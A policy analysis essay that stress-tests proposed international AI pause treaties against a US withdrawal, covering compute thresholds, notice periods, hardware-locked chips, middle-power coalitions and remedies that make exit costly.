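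Canada is an example of successful trade pressure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital services, and within two days Canada said it would repeal the tax. The threat was specific, and the concession gave American companies exactly what they wanted. The link between American pressure and the AI Act's delays is less clear. American pressure probably made the Omnibus easier to propose, but European industry and late standards explain most of its content.

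The surviving laws also apply to companies based elsewhere. An American company that wants to sell a very large model in the EU has to notify the European Commission, regardless of White House policy. A partner with a big market can therefore recover some of the information that the US government stopped collecting, though only about models that companies choose to sell there. But the EU, South Korea and California each collect reports under their own laws, and none of those laws requires them to share the reports with one another.

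## Pause agreements: draft texts tested against the largest party's exit

The EU, South Korea and California regulate the largest AI models, but no governments have agreed to stop developers from building them. Even the November Paris declaration set no level of risk at which a developer must stop. The evidence on pauses therefore comes from draft texts and arguments about them.

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, wrote one of the most detailed drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at all mental work. The researchers want the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades, and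 concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Compute limits and a council of two

The draft treaty sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. It also bans further training of older models above 10²³.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

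Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the earlier worked example, used about 38 times the upper limit. Research that would make training more efficient is also forbidden, since it would let developers do more within the limit.

Members would have 120 days to move their AI chips into declared, monitored buildings, except for clusters no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their theoretical top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

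An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. Other treaty members can recommend amendments but have no vote unless the Council admits them.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Council approves or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it can still face what the draft calls "protective actions". These can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, all as a last resort against a state trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues made withdrawal this hard because they feared one country's exit would lead others to follow.

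### If Washington gives notice

Suppose this treaty takes effect in January 2028 and the United States gives notice in June 2029. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing power in October 2025 at about 75 per cent, against 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the EU. (The two Abecassises are different people.) By its count, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s. Those chips, worth about $34 billion at the 2025 price, would have to be shipped abroad or destroyed, and China could veto any proposed destination.

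A government that wanted to resume training would more likely expel the inspectors and keep its chips than give them up. A single site with 100,000 H100s, working at 40 per cent of top speed, would pass the treaty's limit in about seven hours and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. The year's notice therefore protects the other parties only while inspectors are still on site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might need a decade or more to break out if everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories, but they let members keep chips so that people can keep using existing AI.

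The Council could do little about an American breach. The United States would presumably keep its seat during the notice year, and could use it to block a finding of violation or a surprise inspection. Any member may take protective action without asking the Council first, but only China could seriously threaten the United States, and both have nuclear weapons.

Some writers think such a threat would work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable a rival's AI project before it can dominate them. *The Closing Window* (2026) more cautiously accepts that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is reasonable when the offender is weak, but a government could be very worried about AI and still think a war with the United States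 more dangerous.

The smaller members have milder options. The Netherlands and Japan could stop selling and servicing chip-making machines, which would slow the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running.

Once the United States had left, China would be the only member of the Council, unless the two had already admitted others. China could then amend the treaty alone. Medium-sized training runs need an American inspector's approval, so they would stop everywhere until China made an amendment. Britain or Japan might still favour the pause but refuse to stay in a treaty run by China alone. Drafters could reduce this danger by giving several middle-sized states Council seats from the start and specifying who would replace a departing member.

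### The price of waiting, and of a return

China would lose most by continuing to pause. Its models have been about seven months behind American ones. If that gap held during the pause and American developers then resumed at their old speed, it would grow to 19 months if China paused for another year. A country without frontier developers would lose less by continuing, but its restraint would also achieve very little, because the effect of a pause depends mostly on the country that restrains itself least.

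The cap would also weaken. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If American research resumed and the results spread, the remaining members would have to lower their limit from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ after one year, and to about 10²³ after two, to hold abilities where they were.

The withdrawal article sets no terms for return if, for example, the United States wanted to rejoin a year after leaving. The treaty restricts training much more than use, so American companies might be able to keep running the models they had built while the country was out. The leading state could therefore gain a permanent advantage by leaving for a short time, and the other parties would know this when they decided whether to wait. They could demand that it delete the new models as a condition of readmission, but deletion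 is hard to check because a copy fits on a few storage drives.

### How long should notice be?

In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a cap on training compute and that none of them can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

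Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight earlier agreements:

- the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons
- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the treaty banning nuclear weapons
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Paris Agreement
- the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, with its Montreal Protocol

None of these treaties sets conditions for ending once its purpose has been achieved. Most of their exit terms deal with a state that wants to leave early. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, START required six, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve. The Washington Naval Treaty was unusual because one member's notice ended it for all members two years later. Japan gave that notice in 1934.

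An AI agreement also needs rules for raising its limits, which Finke calls relaxation conditions. He judges each option by whether it tracks the real danger, whether members can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and whether it has worked before.

A fixed time limit is simple to verify, but it would expire whether or not AI had become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Members could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the restrictions might stage an accident. Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, although experts disagree about what would count as enough. Members could also wait for a joint global AI project, but if it needed a particular state's participation, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

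Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If members cannot agree on the conditions by then, they can extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. This approach borrows from the ozone agreements, in which governments committed themselves to research before they settled on binding cuts. Finke's limits, however, would apply from the first day.

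He would let a member leave on four months' notice. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the signatories and begun to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free of the agreement by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010.

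This is a good argument about outsiders, but it does not fit a leader that simply changes its mind. A signatory facing a new rival wants a short notice period so it can react, while partners facing the leader's exit want a long one to bargain, prepare or persuade it to stay. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

If the United States gave notice in June 2029, it would be free of the agreement in October. It would not have to surrender any chips and would face no agreed penalty, only damage to its reputation. Schmidt's figures on treaty exits suggest that this damage would not restrain it much.

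A short notice period also gives every partner with a developer to protect a reason to give notice immediately, even if it hopes the agreement survives. If China gives notice on the day it hears that the United States has done so, both are free of the agreement on the same day, but if it waits three months to see whether Washington is serious, American developers get a three-month start. A partner could cancel its notice later, as North Korea did in 1993 when it reversed its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But several notices at once would make the agreement appear to be collapsing, and might cause it to collapse.

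If the United States sought to rejoin in October 2030, a little over two years of the agreement's original term would remain, but the agreement might already have ended.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Finke assumes that nobody can control anyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on hardware guarantees, consider what governments could do if they had such control. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small security processor, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and block forbidden work.

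This allows two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, chips report what they do but stay unlocked, and members retaliate if they see a breach. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block banned training, and no member can rewrite the rules alone.

Aarne and Petrie suspect that an agreement based on verification would be steadier than one based on locked chips, although locked chips sound safer. If one side secretly finds a way round the locks, it can build up a lead while its rivals work out how to unlock their own chips. If nobody's chips are locked, a cheat gains little, because the others can resume as soon as they detect the breach.

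Their model has two equal powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. With *p* as the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* as the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, the agreement is stable when

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

Aarne and Petrie set *W* to 1.5 and *p* to 0.1, for example. Defection is then worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.74, and they think quick detection would usually keep *q* below that. They also give a level of risk above which no chance of winning would justify defecting, but their formula for it, *p* > 1/*W*, is mistaken. The inequality above gives *p* > 1 − 1/*W*, a threshold of one in three when *W* is 1.5.

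*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to question the common view that a pause must go against a state's interest. But Aarne and Petrie model equal powers, which is a poor match for a country with three-quarters of the computing power. The table uses their inequality to show how high the leader must believe the risk of catastrophe is before it prefers to stay in the agreement.

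| Leader's chance of winning a race | Risk needed if winning is worth 1.5 | Risk needed if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | Any risk at all |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A leader that felt sure of winning would need to see a far higher risk than that to stay in a pause. They suggest the weaker side could offer concessions to make staying more attractive. They admit that the model treats conquest by a rival as no better than extinction, which probably makes pauses look too stable.

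The argument for verification also concerns secret cheating, while the stress test concerns an open exit. In the test, the United States announces in June 2029 that it is leaving. With unlocked chips, it can resume the paused work that day. China can do the same, so it loses no time. Smaller partners have too little computing power for their response to matter. The agreement therefore depends mostly on China's threat to resume, and carrying out that threat ends the pause in a sudden race.

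With locked chips, the United States would have to break the locks or make new chips without them. No country has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, so the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese could delay production of unlocked ones. The locks therefore serve the partners better if the exit is announced, provided they hold. But if the rules on every chip expire unless all the major powers sign a renewal, a departing leader could refuse to sign and leave its partners' chips unable to do most work.

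A return after a year would be awkward under either system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that had broken the agreement could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. Inspectors might then establish what its chips were doing from that point on, but its rivals would still wonder what it had trained during the year away.

### Middle powers on their own

A coalition formed without the United States would not face the risk of a US withdrawal. But BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reports that one speaker at an event in Ottawa in June 2026 said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause. Another speaker, it reports, had met employees of the leading AI companies who wanted middle powers to act because they did not think the American government was reliable.

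Abecassis, Barry and their 27 co-authors, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose that middle powers build frontier AI together. They argue that a country that cannot build its own must rely on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can cut off, or avoid them and fall behind. The cost of a leading training run might rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, which a group could afford but most countries could not afford alone. Europe planned five large computing centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

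Such a partnership would give its members a model that Washington could not withdraw, and something to trade in negotiations. But the blueprint acknowledges in two endnotes that the computing power would in practice come from American-made chips. The United States could cut off the project's supply with an export rule, and it has changed those rules often. The partnership would also make a pause harder to negotiate. *The Closing Window* warns that every additional developer is another party to satisfy, and a group that had just spent billions on catching up would be reluctant to stop.

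Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China at every stage of AI production and should not try to be self-sufficient. Forethought, a research group, advises them not to build frontier models and to invest instead in factories, robots and semiconductors, which powerful AI will need. This fits the record of the Netherlands and Japan, which have gained more influence from their machines than from their AI models.

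The AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture propose that middle powers pressure the superpowers. Members would stop exporting AI hardware to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of their AI services. Penalties would grow as an outsider's research became more dangerous, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together easily meet the output threshold but have only about 9 per cent of the population, so the plan probably needs India or several other large developing countries.

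In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take, but sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy. The sanctions record mostly supports him. European governments could not keep their own companies trading with Iran against American penalties, and under the plan they would be asking those companies to give up American AI. Members would also have to stay united while Washington offered each of them a separate deal. But ASML's machines are much harder to replace than European trade with Iran was, and the plan calls for all members to impose penalties together so that retaliation does not fall on one member alone.

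Gideon Rachman doubts the broader idea of middle powers acting together. The summary of his column, The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), calls smaller nations "already dangerously dependent" and predicts that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Chatham House describes the opposite strategy, in which a country commits itself to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access and protection. Such a guarantee may be worth little, since close allies lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else in June 2026. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate. They could cooperate on testing without either superpower, but stopping development is different because nearly all the chips are in the United States and China.

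### What would make leaving expensive?

If a pause depends on the United States taking part, its drafters have to deter a US exit or limit the damage from one. The options differ greatly in what an American president would have to do to undo them.

| Remedy | What the leader must do to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification by the Senate | Give notice, usually on the president's decision alone | Hard to obtain, easy to leave |
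| A domestic statute | Get Congress to repeal it | The president may not enforce it |
| Duties in stages | Skip the next stage | Early stages restrain nobody much |
| Chips held abroad | Abandon them or get them back from the host | The leader may never agree to it |
| Entry above a membership threshold | Nothing, if membership may later fall below it | One large state can prevent the start |

Senate approval of a treaty does little to stop a president from leaving it. President Bush left the missile-defence treaty, and President Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties, all without a vote in Congress. Congress can try to prevent this by law, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without its consent, but no court has tested that law.

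A statute is stronger because it stays in force even if the president leaves the treaty. Scher and colleagues point to the American laws that implement the chemical weapons and ozone treaties. If Congress made large training runs a crime, a president who wanted to resume them would have to get new legislation or ask companies to trust that no later government would prosecute them. Investors might find that risk hard to accept.

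Introducing commitments in stages reduces what partners have at risk when the leader leaves. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration and set up ways to share information. The two countries then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits and inspections. If the United States stopped at the second stage, its partners would have given up some secrecy without limiting their AI development. Each stage should require the leader to act before its partners or at the same time, so that they do not shut down chips based only on a promise.

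The strongest penalty would come from placing chips in other countries, which could seize them after an exit. For every 100,000 H100s abroad, the United States would risk about $3 billion of hardware at 2025 prices, and much more in lost time. Scher and colleagues mention this option and switches that would let Washington and Beijing shut down each other's clusters, but their draft includes neither. Hosting would give a smaller state real power, but Washington could threaten its trade or defence until it released the chips, so several hosts would be safer than one.

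A membership threshold protects partners before the agreement takes effect. The nuclear test ban shows the risk of setting it too high, because the United States and several other countries still haven't ratified it. For a pause, the threshold should count computing power, because a coalition could meet ControlAI and Conjecture's test of output and population while controlling very few of the relevant chips. The United States has three-quarters of the world's computing power, so any threshold above a quarter would require it to join.

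The same figure could trigger an exit rule. If members' share of computing power fell below it, all members' limits would be suspended at once, much as Japan's notice ended the naval treaty for all its members. Partners would not have to choose between making a useless sacrifice and breaking their word, and a president considering an exit would know that China's developers would be freed from the limits on the same day. But a single American decision to leave would end the whole pause, including any part of it that still slowed development elsewhere. Reports and inspections could continue under a separate agreement without this rule, so the remaining members could still see what one another were building.
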